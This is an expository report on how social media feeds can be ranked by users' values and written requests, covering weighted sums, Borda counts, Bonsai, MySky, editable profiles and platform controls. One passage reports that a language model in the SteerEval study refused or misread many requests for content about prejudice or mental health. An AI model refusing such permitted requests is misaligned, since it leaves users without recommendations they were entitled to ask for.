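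A quota fails when there aren't enough suitable posts to fill it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that their system could not amplify achievement for a user whose feed contained no posts about it. A weighted sum hides this problem because it ranks whatever posts are available. With a quota, the designer has to choose between a shorter list and weaker posts. The researchers also suggest that a platform could let people change how common a value is in their feed only within a certain range of what other users see, so that nobody could filter out a competing value completely.

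### Points for position

Sometimes the quantities to combine have no common unit. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for building feeds from written requests, which has to combine a relevance score up to 10, the age of a post and its popularity (likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies). Adding these together would require deciding how many likes equal an hour of age. The tool uses a weighted Borda count, which ranks the posts separately on each criterion, multiplies each post's position by the weight of that criterion and adds up the results. The post with the lowest total comes first. Because only position counts, the most popular post gains the same advantage whether it has 500 likes or 50,000.

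The next table applies the method to the four posts. Tied posts each get the average of their positions. The user wants less pleasure, so the posts with the least of it come first, and the weight is 0.5.

| Post | Position, caring (× 1) | Position, achievement (× 0.25) | Position, least pleasure (× 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rota | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| B: councillor | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.25 |
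| C: cake | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.75 |
| D: timetable | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5.75 |

The order is the same as under the weighted sum, but it is less stable, because adding a post can reverse the order of two others. That can't happen under a weighted sum. For example, if a new post scores 3 for caring and 0 for the other two values, it falls between the cake and the councillor on caring and pushes the councillor down a place. The cake's total becomes 5.375 and the councillor's 5.5, so the cake moves ahead, although neither post has changed and the user has changed nothing.

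Borda counts work less well for values than for hours and likes. If only three posts in 200 express humility, the other 197 share position 102, so even a slight expression of humility lifts a post by about a hundred places, the same overcorrection that standardising produces.

The published procedure for Bonsai has a similar problem with relevance. Its age and popularity rankings include every post it collected, but its relevance ranking includes only the posts that pass a relevance filter. If 100 posts out of 1,000 pass, their relevance positions run from 1 to 100, while their age positions can be anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Age would then count for about ten times as much as relevance in the feed of a user who weights the two equally.

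A filter can exclude a kind of post entirely, which a negative weight can't. Users of Bonsai can mark a kind of post "show less often", which lowers its relevance score, or "never show", which removes it before the ranking starts. In the weighted sum, the cake post still ranks above the timetable despite its 4 for pleasure, and at full strength on both values it would score 3. Even a weight of −1 for pleasure only cancels out the score for caring. If the user means "never", perhaps because he is recovering from an eating disorder, he needs the filter. But he can't tell when the filter has removed a post by mistake, whereas a post ranked too low is still in the feed.

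### Wishes with conditions

A weighted sum can't reward caring only in political posts, even if it includes a score for politics. A post that is both political and caring gains what politics adds plus what caring adds, so raising it also raises posts that are only political, posts that are only caring, or both, even though the user wanted both kinds left where they were.

A conditional rule instead counts the caring score only if the post is political. Only the councillor's post is, so it keeps its score of 3.5. The rota drops to 0, level with the timetable, and the cake falls to −2 because it loses its caring points while its pleasure score still counts against it. The result looks perverse for this user but is right for somebody who gets enough kindness from friends and wants to find some in politics.

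Conditions can also reverse a preference. The participant who valued nature but turned it down on Twitter seems to have wanted more nature in general and less of it in arguments, but her slider didn't let her set that condition.

Combinations of values raise the same difficulty. The viewer who liked caring posts and plain successes, but not a fundraiser boasting about the total, objected to the two values appearing together. A designer can add a term that subtracts points when they do, such as 0.35 times the caring score times the achievement score. With the present user's weights, the fundraiser's post, which scores 4 on both values, falls from 5 to −0.6 and ranks below the timetable. But the councillor's post falls to −0.7, and a nurse's post that mentions her patients while announcing a prize would fall too. The term penalises every mixture of caring and achievement, whether or not the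 writer is boasting. Nineteen values also form 171 pairs, which is too many for sliders.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting users join values with "and" and "or". For "caring or equality", a post could receive the higher of its two scores, which also avoids double counting. For "caring and equality", it could receive the lower, so that it has to express both. They warn that more complex rules are harder to interpret and govern. Combining classifiers also compounds their errors. Two classifiers, one for politics and one for caring, would both be right about only 66% of posts if each had the 81.2% accuracy that Kolluri and colleagues measured for their values and the classifiers' mistakes were unrelated.

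People can already build Bluesky feeds by setting conditions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* describes two tools for this, Skyfeed and Graze, which combine building blocks such as topics, keywords, emotional signals and authors. It reports that people have used such tools to publish tens of thousands of feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. But El Malki and colleagues observe that a person who wants more thoughtful posts from experts on climate policy must first turn that wish into lists, keywords and filters, and then keep adjusting them as their interests and the platform change.

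## Turning written instructions into a feed

A language model can do much of this conversion. The user describes the feed in ordinary sentences, and the model uses the description to select where to look for posts, write rules for judging them and score each one. The system doesn't need a fixed list of values, so users can ask for dry humour, fewer boasts or news that leaves them less cynical. But the feed then depends on how the model interprets their words.

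El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai to work this way on Bluesky. In March 2026, Bluesky released its own feed builder, Attie. Facebook and Threads also accept written requests.

### One request, step by step

In Bonsai's planning stage, GPT-4o turns a user's written request into five to eight single-word search terms, starting with the most obvious. For the request "I want posts about cute dogs and cats", El Malki and colleagues give the example "dogs", "cats", "pets", "animals", "cute" and "adorable". Bonsai looks for the terms in the titles and descriptions of 1,277 custom feeds, 205 starter packs (sets of accounts to follow) and 300 lists. It also drafts rules under two headings, "Include posts about" and "Limit posts about". The user can edit the sources and the rules, and Bonsai then searches again with the edited rules.

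A pet feed pictured in the paper draws on a custom feed called "Tuxedo Cats", the accounts the user follows, and searches for "cat" and "dog". Its rules favour adorable photos and videos and practical pet care tips. They limit distressing animal content and posts unrelated to pets. The user chooses how strongly each rule applies.

In the sourcing stage, Bonsai collects posts from the past 96 hours, up to 100 from each source. GPT-4o then scores every post from 0 to 10 against the rules. The next table applies the scale to five invented posts.

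| Rule that applies | Score | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer cute photos and videos | 8–10 | A puppy asleep in his dinner bowl |
| Prefer pet care tips | 5–7 | How to clip a cat's claws |
| None | 3–4 | A history of the dachshund |
| Show distressing posts less often | 1–2 | An owner describes her old dog's last day |
| Never show posts unrelated to pets | 0 | A bus timetable |

Bonsai removes posts that score 0 and orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using a weighted Borda count. Users choose the balance from four presets, such as "Focused", which favours relevance, and "Trending", which favours popularity. The feed updates every 30 minutes.

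GPT-4o's instructions differ slightly from this scale. For example, a post loosely related to a "preferred" subject can get a 4, the same score as a post that matches no rule. GPT-4o is also told that the user wants a diverse feed with posts beyond their stated preferences. If this user had not excluded posts unrelated to pets, the bus timetable would probably have stayed in the feed with a score of 3 or 4.

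### Fifteen users and 36 feeds

El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. Seven people then judged 420 posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' written rules. They rated 70% of the posts relevant, including 26% perfectly relevant, and 16% not relevant. Another 7% should have been excluded because they were of a kind the user had asked to avoid, which would be three or four posts in a feed of 50.

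Bonsai therefore follows its rules fairly well. The check doesn't show how much the scoring helped, because the judges did not rate a comparison feed of unscored posts from the same sources. The check also treats the written rules as correct, so a post that matched a rule would count as relevant even if the rule misstated what the user wanted.

Most requests were more concrete than a value. Of the 36 feeds that participants built, 20 combined several topics and 16 covered a single interest, such as college basketball. For many feeds, participants specified a format, a language or a place. For 15, they asked Bonsai to filter something out, and some of these requests were closer to values, such as one to avoid posts that farm outrage.

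Participants found some wishes hard to put into words. One wanted a feed that suited their sense of humour but struggled to describe it. Another kept seeing posts that recommended a tool without quite being advertisements, and couldn't define what was wrong with them. Others could describe what they wanted but were uncomfortable writing it down. One wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when other people had to live through the conflict.

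The first draft of a feed took little effort. One participant who had long used other feed builders got a nearly finished feed in five minutes and thought those tools would have taken hours. Refining the feed was harder. Four participants put in significant effort and found it worthwhile, and five made minimal edits because the feed was already good enough. For the other six, the first feed fell short, and they either stopped using it or built a different one. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to "continue to be lazy".

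### Adjusting a feed while reading it

Several participants wanted to correct their feeds without leaving Bluesky. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, describe Pilot, a modified Bluesky app that allows this without a language model. Users choose source feeds, filter posts by keyword or author, and give keywords and authors weights. While the control panel is open, Pilot highlights authors and some keywords in each post, and users can click on one to filter it or change its weight. Pilot then orders the posts by

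$$\text{priority} = -\log(2 + \text{age in hours}) + \text{weights}$$

If the logarithm is natural, a weight of 1 keeps a post above a brand-new one for about three and a half hours, and a weight of 5 keeps it there for about twelve days. Most users would not guess these durations from the weights. In a study with seven people, one changed weights only by 1 at a time, while three used steps of 5 or more. Two people had trouble working out how much to change them.

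All seven said they felt more in control, and several valued seeing the effect of a change immediately. But each had used Pilot for no more than about half an hour, and six worked or studied in scientific or technical fields.

Keywords also limited what participants could ask for. One participant couldn't find words that would catch political posts, so she demoted their authors. Another excluded the word "hard" to avoid discussions of a game's difficulty. In a general feed, that filter would also hide a post about a neighbour's hard week.

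### Labelling examples, writing rules and prompting

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared keyword rules, written prompts and labelling examples as ways to build a comment filter. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to filter comments on videos about gun control. Each person first marked 100 comments "keep" or "remove" as a personal test set, then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each method, in random order. The prompts went to a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

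Suppose someone would remove 35 of the 100 comments, which was the average in the study. A filter removes 40, including 28 of those 35. Its precision, the share of removed comments that the person would also remove, is 70%. Its recall, the share of unwanted comments that it removed, is 80%.

Prompts had higher recall than rules by 23 percentage points and higher recall than labelling by 21. Their precision did not differ significantly from either method's, and all three had almost the same overall accuracy. By a rough calculation from these averages, of every hundred comments, prompts removed about eight more unwanted ones than rules did, but also about eight more that the person wanted to keep. Prompting therefore suits people who would rather lose some good posts than see bad ones.

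Prompts also stopped improving early, reaching on average 95% of their best combined score for precision and recall within five minutes. Participants said the model interpreted their descriptions too broadly. One couldn't get it to distinguish mild insults from harmful attacks, and another couldn't get it to separate threats from ordinary uses of "shoot" and "kill". A third found that it had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but they would still need information about which comments each person wants removed.

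Participants did not clearly prefer one method overall. They found rules easiest for particular topics or events, such as a bombing they didn't want to read about, and prompts easiest for general preferences they could define. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise unwanted comments but not describe them. Labelling may therefore suit somebody who wants to see less status-seeking, since most people can spot a boast more easily than they can define one.

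### Editable text profiles

Some recommenders summarise a person's past behaviour in ordinary language, so the person doesn't have to write instructions from scratch. The person can edit the summary, and the recommender uses the edited text to choose or rank items.

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such edits change a ranking of films. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote each profile from 50 films that a user had rated. The researchers then added a request for more or less of a genre or of something from a content warning, such as "the dog dies". Each test ranked 100 films, half of which matched the request. The researchers measured the chance that a matching film would rank above a non-matching one, which is 50% in a random order. The table shows the average change in percentage points across 940 tests.

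| Method | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film, one sentence added to profile | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| The same, but with the whole profile rewritten | +5.9 | −3.8 |
| One sentence added, film descriptions state whether they match | +13.0 | −16.8 |
| Ranking by embeddings, one sentence added | +6.4 | +4.7 |

When recommendations were based on embeddings, asking for less of something produced more of it. A profile with the phrase "does not want to see mystery films" still mentions mystery, so its embedding moves closer to those of mystery films. A feed that used this method could show more status-seeking content to a user who asked for less.

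The third row shows how much worse the ranking is when the language model lacks information about which items match. The model normally received only each film's title and a short description. Requests about genres worked much better than requests about content warnings, and a request to avoid films in which the dog dies had almost no effect (−0.1 points). Like content warnings, the values a post expresses are rarely stated explicitly, but a feed system can at least process the whole post.

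In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) make written requests practical for large catalogues. A language model rates how well films satisfy 220,000 simulated requests, and a faster embedding model learns to predict these ratings. The prediction is then added to the ranking formula as a weighted term. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried this system and a version with only genre and decade filters. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing their preferences 6.2 with written requests and 3.2 without. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendations 5.7 with written requests and 4.9 without. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) reports that editable profiles preserved most of the ranking quality of seven standard recommenders for clothes, film trailers and music. Edits, including statements of dislike, moved the results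 in the intended direction.

Instagram already uses an editable profile on a large scale. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the system behind its "Your Algorithm" page, which lists interests that Meta has inferred and lets users add or remove them. In a review by 393 users, about 88.5% of the listed interests were accurate. On average, Instagram showed users a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. A separate model classified 87.2% of the videos shown for added interests as on topic.

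The page accounts for only part of the 79.6%, since many people would have received a matching video anyway. In a randomised test with a slightly narrower measure, switching off everything that acts on added interests lowered same-day delivery of matching videos by only 33.5 percentage points. Users liked videos that matched their added interests more often than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but spent 10% less time on each.

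### How "less cynical" becomes a list of topics

A goal such as "I want to be less cynical" is harder to match with videos than an interest such as painting, because it describes a change in the user instead of a kind of post. Bonsai would have to reduce the goal to single words, perhaps "hope", "kindness" and "community", and look for sources with those words in their titles or descriptions. The headings "Include posts about" and "Limit posts about" also call for topics, so the rules might favour good news and volunteering and limit politics and scandal.

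This feed would probably contain many inspirational quotations. It could easily miss the rota to cook for Mrs Okafor, because the word "kindness" doesn't appear in it. It might also hide a report that a council had caught a corrupt official, even though reading it could restore some of the reader's trust. The reader might approve every rule and still get a feed of posts about optimism that doesn't make her any less cynical.

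This loss is so far an inference from how Bonsai works. El Malki and colleagues did not measure how often a value was turned into a list of topics. Their relevance check could not detect this change, because a post about kindness would match a rule about kindness.

Models and their designers also fill gaps in a request with assumptions, such as Bonsai's assumption that everybody wants diversity. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that merges each new request into a stored profile, adds related interests and removes contradictory entries. If a user wants more caring posts but fewer charity appeals, the system might treat the two requests as contradictory and drop one. Its scoring module reached 98.85% accuracy in offline tests, but even perfect matching of posts to a profile can produce the wrong feed if the profile is wrong. In CTRL-Rec, a language model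 supplies all the training ratings, so the results of a request for caring posts would depend on what that model rates as caring.

These assumptions are part of the published designs, but their effect on people's feeds is mostly unmeasured. Some direct evidence of misreading comes from Zhou and colleagues, who dropped 53 of 128 content warnings from their main results because the model refused or badly misinterpreted the request in more than a quarter of its answers. This often happened with requests for more content about prejudice or mental health. Someone who asks for such posts because they want to support the people who write them could also be refused.

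Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of wording. Strongly worded requests for more of something moved the ranking by 5.7 points and weaker ones by 4.7, as users would presumably want. But sensitivity to wording is a problem when the meaning stays the same. When a language model rather than the researchers wrote the added sentence, the effect of requests for less of something fell by about a quarter. These are averages for films, so they don't show how much one person's social media feed would change if she wrote "kindness" instead of "caring".

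### Letting users correct the interpretation

One remedy is to show users how the system has interpreted their request. Shape Your Feed sends a message confirming its interpretation before it changes the ranking, and Bonsai displays its rules so that users can edit them. Participants in the Bonsai study could usually connect posts with the rules, but some did not know what to change because they could not tell which source a post had come from.

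The display also needs to show what the system cannot do. One participant asked Bonsai for more users in their local area. Bonsai has no data on where accounts or posts come from, but it still suggested sources, and the participant only discovered the problem when the feed was disappointing.

Instagram's list shows that people can spot a wrong inference when the system names it. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from videos they had watched without any personal interest, and 29% were passing interests. Mistakes about values are harder to spot, because "include posts about kindness" looks like a sensible reading of "I want to be less cynical".

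Example posts would reveal more about what the user wants. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system could propose prompts based on posts the user has labelled, and some participants in the Bonsai study wanted to give examples of posts they liked or disliked. A system could also draft two interpretations of a request and show the user posts that the two would treat differently. For the reader who wants to be less cynical, the report about the corrupt official would be a good test. If she wants to see it, she can correct the rule against scandal by saying so, without having to define cynicism.

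Such questions need to be easy to answer while reading. *Evaluating Email Digests as an Interface for Intentional Social Media Consumption* (2026) tested an extension of Bonsai that emailed selected posts to 17 people, with feedback buttons beside the posts. The buttons showed promise, but the friction of being redirected out of the email and a lack of transparency limited their usefulness.

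## Where values enter the pipeline and how much engagement remains

A system that has interpreted a request correctly must still apply it at some stage between collecting posts and showing them, and the same weights produce different feeds depending on the stage.

The user in the weighted-sum example set caring to 1, achievement to 0.25 and pleasure to −0.5. The next table shows the total for each of his four posts divided by the highest total, so that value scores run from 0 to 1, along with invented engagement scores. The bus timetable has a high engagement score because half the town is sharing it during a strike.

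| Post | Value score | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|
| A: cooking rota | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B: councillor's successes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C: the widower's cake | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D: bus timetable | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the feed has room for only two posts.

| What the user's weights do | Feed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (engagement alone selects and orders) | C, D |
| Reorder the two posts that engagement selected | C, D |
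| Count equally with engagement in one score | C, A |
| Select two posts, which engagement then orders | B, A |
| Select and order | A, B |

In the second row, the weights change nothing because the platform discarded the rota before they could act.

### Reordering what the platform has chosen

Browser extensions usually work as in the second row. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how an extension intercepts the posts the platform sends to the browser, has a model score them, and reorders them on the page. The extension doesn't need the platform's cooperation, but it normally receives only posts the platform has already selected from its inventory.

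Alexandria, the extension with the library of 78 values, silently scrolls through X's "For You" feed before displaying it and collects about 70 posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, using an extension that received the top 30 to 50 items. By comparison, X's own ranking starts from a few thousand posts.

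These differences matter most for rare values. If one post in a hundred strongly expresses caring, and the platform neither favours nor avoids such posts in its selection, the chances are as follows.

| Posts available | Expected number of caring posts | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 70 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 20 | almost 0 |

X's ranking slightly demoted the group of values that includes caring, which probably makes a batch less likely to contain caring posts. If a batch contains none, the caring slider has no effect at any setting.

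Requests for less of something are easier for an extension to carry out than requests for more, so it can often provide "less status-seeking" when it can't provide "more caring". Piccardi and colleagues point out that an extension can push a post down the feed by a fixed number of places, say 100, or by a distance that depends on the post's score. It can also remove the post, as an ad blocker would. But the platform still chooses which posts fill the gaps, so the researchers advise recording what people saw instead.

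Alexandria's ranking formula contains no engagement term, but engagement still determines which 70 posts the formula can rank. Kolluri and colleagues present this as an advantage because it keeps the feed somewhat relevant to the user. Their argument is reasonable, since a post's value score is the same for everyone and another part of the system has to account for who the user is. For example, a cooking rota for a stranger in another city may score 6 for caring but be of no use to the user.

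The extension may also influence the inventory indirectly. If the user likes the caring posts it moves to the top, X will record those likes and may later supply more posts like them.

### Bringing in posts from elsewhere

An extension can collect more posts to rank by scrolling further before it shows the feed, but the user then waits longer. The extension can also insert posts that the platform did not select, and Piccardi and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them.

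The first option is to generate new posts. These need working buttons for likes, replies and shares, because a broken button would disrupt normal use. They would also be a poor substitute for real posts for a user who wants to see more caring, since a generated post about someone cooking for a friend, for example, would not show something a real person did.

Another way is to monitor public accounts that often post suitable material. This requires constantly collecting and scoring posts in the background, and access to the data may be expensive. The method also suits some values better than others. A designer can list organisations that post about nature, but people who organise cooking rotas are harder to list because they are mostly private individuals who do so once or twice a year.

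The extension can also copy posts from other users' feeds. These posts are authentic, but some may be private, and they can lose their meaning out of context. For example, a stranger might not understand a post asking neighbours "Who can cook on Thursday?"

Stray, Baker and colleagues inserted posts on a large scale. One of their rankings added news from 95 outlets, matched to each user's interests, up to 15% of the feed. Two others replaced political posts with ones selected by the researchers' models. The researchers suspect that some of their rankings displaced posts that people had valued from accounts they followed.

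### Adding engagement to the sum

A designer who controls the ranking formula can combine engagement and value in one score:

$$S = \alpha \times \text{engagement} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{value}$$

Here *α* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much engagement counts. The table applies the formula to the four posts.

| *α* | A: rota | B: councillor | C: cake | D: timetable | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
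| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.16 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | C, A, B, D |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.64 | C, D, B, A |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | C, D, B, A |

When engagement and values are weighted equally, the cake post ranks first, although the user asked for less of the pleasure it expresses. The rota post ranks first only when *α* is below about 0.46, and above 0.625 it ranks below even the bus timetable. The user's weights are the same in every row, so whoever sets *α* decides how much they affect the ranking. A platform could give him all 19 sliders, set *α* to 0.9, and truthfully tell him that his settings enter the ranking, but these four posts would still appear in the same order as if ranked by engagement alone.

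*α* is also hard to interpret on its own because its effect depends on the scales of the two scores. If the engagement scores were ten times smaller, ranging from 0.02 to 0.09, the rota would rank first until *α* reached about 0.9. A setting of 0.5 gives engagement and value equal influence only if both scores vary by about the same amount from post to post.

Rescaling the scores can also reorder posts that haven't changed. Suppose *α* is 0.4, so the rota scores 0.68 and the cake 0.60. Then a post arrives with the maximum of 6 for both caring and achievement, which gives it a total of 7.5. If the system divides every total by the highest one in the batch, the value scores of the other posts shrink by a third. The cake then ranks above the rota, by 0.52 to 0.48. Dividing by the same number every time would prevent this.

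Dividing by the highest total also removes the strength of the user's request, so if the user moves only the caring slider, the order is the same at 0.25 as at 1. An engagement term can make the two settings differ, provided that the system rescales the caring scores before applying the weight. For example, it could divide each post's caring score by 6, multiply the result by the slider setting and add the product to engagement. The order is then cake, timetable, rota, councillor at 0.25, and the rota moves ahead of the timetable at 1.

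### A feed with the controls on show

MySky, a Bluesky feed run by researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University, scores posts for both engagement and constructiveness and lets users adjust the mix. The researchers first called it GreenEarth, a pun on Bluesky, but most people thought the feed was about climate change. Stray (2026) announced the new name on 28 August in *GreenEarth is now MySky*.

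The settings panel follows the order of the pipeline. It starts with the sources of posts. A screenshot in DiResta and Kramer (2026), *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, shows these settings:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Posts that those accounts liked | 20% |
| Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| Popular posts from the whole network | 25% |

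Raising one share lowers the others, so users have to choose between sources, much as participants in the news study had to divide ten coins among posts. Another slider sets how far back the feed goes, from a few hours to a week.

None of these sources selects posts based on a value. Three of them, which make up 70% of the total in the screenshot, depend on what someone has already reacted to. A user who sets engagement to zero in the ranking will therefore still get many posts that reached the feed because people liked them. To reduce this influence, the user also has to give a larger share to followed accounts.

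The ranking controls come next. Sliders for engagement and constructiveness both default to 0.50, and a separate slider controls politics. In the example with four posts, an even split ranked the cake post above the rota post. Users can change this split on MySky but not on X.

Finally, MySky penalises repeated authors and topics, which can work against a request. Suppose the neighbour who posted the cooking rota posts a second one, and *α* is 0.2, so both score 0.84 before any penalty. If the penalty for a second post were as large as X's was in August, the second rota would fall to 0.525, below the councillor's successes. After a flood, the topic penalty could hold back offers of help because they all concern the flood.

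A panel headed "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how the ranking and variety settings affected its position. If MySky had ranked the cake first, the user could see that engagement supplied 0.45 of the post's score and value only 0.20, and then lower the engagement setting. This is much more useful than guessing which of 38 values to adjust. But the panel covers only posts in the feed, so it can't show why the rota is missing.

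### What counts as constructive

AT Protocol describes a constructive post as one that shows reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and a real attempt to communicate across differences. Favouring such posts is a form of bridging, which promotes posts that help people relate across a divide or that both sides appreciate.

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes how MySky scores posts. MySky tries to distinguish conflict that helps people relate to one another from conflict that only provokes another round of reactions, so anger and strong disagreement can still count as constructive. Reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise a post's score, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. The score builds on classifiers from Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google,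 originally developed to detect toxic comments.

Stray, Baker and colleagues used the same family of classifiers for one of their experimental rankings. They averaged a post's scores for the good qualities and subtracted its average for the bad ones. This favours posts that show several good qualities at once. Suppose the rota scored 0.9 for compassion and 0.1 for each of the other four good qualities, averaging 0.26. A calm argument against a new cycle lane might score only 0.1 for compassion but 0.6 for each of the others, averaging 0.5. If neither post had any bad qualities, the argument would rank higher.

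MySky may combine the qualities differently, but with any single constructiveness slider, users can't raise compassion without also raising reasoning and curiosity. The slider suits people who want better arguments, as many users of a political network probably do, more than people who want fewer arguments and more kindness.

The classifiers also rate a post by its wording, which doesn't show whether people on both sides of a divide appreciate it. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that MySky plans eventually to look at who responds well to a post and where those people are in the network. This would let the feed adapt to local divisions, since a post that helps in Philadelphia might do nothing in Lagos or Karachi.

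### How many people move the sliders

MySky has published its number of users, but there seems to be no public figure for how many have changed the default settings. It could be only a few percent, as with most controls elsewhere. If 3% of MySky's 60,000 daily users had changed the balance, the other 58,200 would still have the one the designers chose.

The real share could be higher. People had to find MySky and add it to Bluesky, so they are probably more interested in controlling their feeds than the average user. A person who adds a feed that advertises constructive conversation has also asked for some of it, even without touching a slider. That argument would not apply if a large platform made the same settings the default for everyone.

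DiResta and Kramer acknowledge that people may keep an even split simply because it is the default. When Meta hid like counts by default, many people left them hidden.

MySky could test how much the default matters by starting half of its new users with engagement at 0.3 and constructiveness at 0.7, and the other half with the reverse. If the two groups had similar settings after a month, the sliders would reflect users' preferences. If most people stayed where they started, the designers would effectively be choosing *α* for them.

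### Cost and delay

Alexandria takes five to ten seconds to prepare a feed. It sends every post to the researchers' server for scoring, and it repeats the whole process when the user changes a setting or scrolls far enough to need more posts. According to Kolluri and colleagues, much of the delay comes from waiting for X to deliver enough posts, so a faster language model would remove only part of it. A larger inventory of posts would make the wait longer.

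A platform, or a feed that runs on its own server, can score posts before anyone opens the app and reuse those scores for every reader. This works well for a fixed value list, because the Schwartz classifier produces all 19 scores for a post in one run, and applying each user's weights then takes only a little arithmetic.

Written requests take more computation because each user's request is different. MySky is working on a component that scores a post's relevance to a user's description of their ideal feed. With 500 candidate posts for each of 60,000 users, refreshing every feed once would take 30 million judgements. A designer could reduce this number by scoring only the top few dozen candidates, but those would probably have been selected based on engagement. Another solution is to train a small, fast model to imitate the language model's judgements, as in the film recommender CTRL-Rec.

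Collecting posts costs money too. According to AT Protocol, running all of MySky's software, which continuously takes in, analyses and indexes every post on the network, costs thousands of dollars a month. At $6,000 a month, for example, the cost per user would be ten cents for a feed with 60,000 users and $60 for a feed with 100. AT Protocol therefore recommends that most developers start with MySky's public interface, which does the heavy processing for them. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) also invites other builders to copy the code so they don't have to start from scratch.

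Finding users can cost more than serving them. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers budgeted $20 per installation of their extension, based on a smaller study in 2022. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that advertisements in 2024, an election year, cost $50 to $90 per installation. At that price, recruiting as many people as use MySky each day would cost $3 million to $5.4 million. People may be more willing to install a useful tool than to join a study, but they also have to keep it. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

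### What only a platform can do

Some of these limits depend on how open the network is. Bluesky lets outsiders collect public posts and run their own feeds, so MySky can choose its candidates instead of reordering someone else's. On X or Facebook, only the company can search the whole inventory for posts that express a value. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed of posts about academic research that a small team runs without a partnership with a centralised platform. Its developers found that people who adopted the feed interacted more with such posts.

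The company also controls the phone app. Stray, Baker and colleagues' extension could change feeds only in desktop browsers, although most social media use happens on mobile devices. Its users would still have seen the platform's usual ranking on their phones.

A change by the platform could also affect what people write. A ranking that applies to everyone gives politicians and journalists a reason to post differently, which an extension with a few thousand users does not. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect such incentives to make their rankings more effective, partly because people who see less polarising material also share less of it. For a user who wants more caring, this could be the greatest benefit, since there would be more caring posts to rank. Wider use would also give people more reason to imitate caring. The researchers' experiment could not measure either effect.

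Platforms may resist lowering *α* because they earn money from the time people spend. The experiment suggests that the effect on that time varies between platforms. Averaged over the five alternative rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These rankings promoted qualities that the researchers had chosen. A feed that followed each user's own priorities could affect viewing time differently, so each platform would need to test its own feed.

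## What the large platforms do with a user's instruction

Large platforms could carry out a user's request more fully than any browser extension, and several now invite requests. In 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began accepting requests written in ordinary sentences. Its announcements are clear about what users can ask for, but much vaguer about how strongly and for how long the ranking will follow a request.

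### Buttons, lists and prompts

Facebook's simplest control is a pair of buttons. According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), "Show more" temporarily raises the ranking score of a post and others like it, and "Show less" temporarily lowers it. Facebook has since renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested". Pressing "Not interested" on the post about the corner office doesn't show whether the viewer dislikes boasting, office life or the acquaintance who wrote it. Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook may now follow either button with questions that users answer in their own words.

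The same release, on 13 October 2026, added a written prompt to a feature called "Your Algorithm", so users can describe what they want more or less of in Feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt within the same session.

Facebook, like Instagram, also lets users edit a list of topics it has inferred from their activity. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained how such lists became possible in a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Ranking systems have long used embeddings, which place similar posts close together. A photo of an outfit worn by the actor Colman Domingo is near his stylist's video about menswear, and both are near the topic "men's fashion". Until recently the system held these positions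 only as numbers. A language model can now name a cluster of posts, so a user can read the name and remove that topic from the list. Instagram tested its list on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to Social Media Today (2026).

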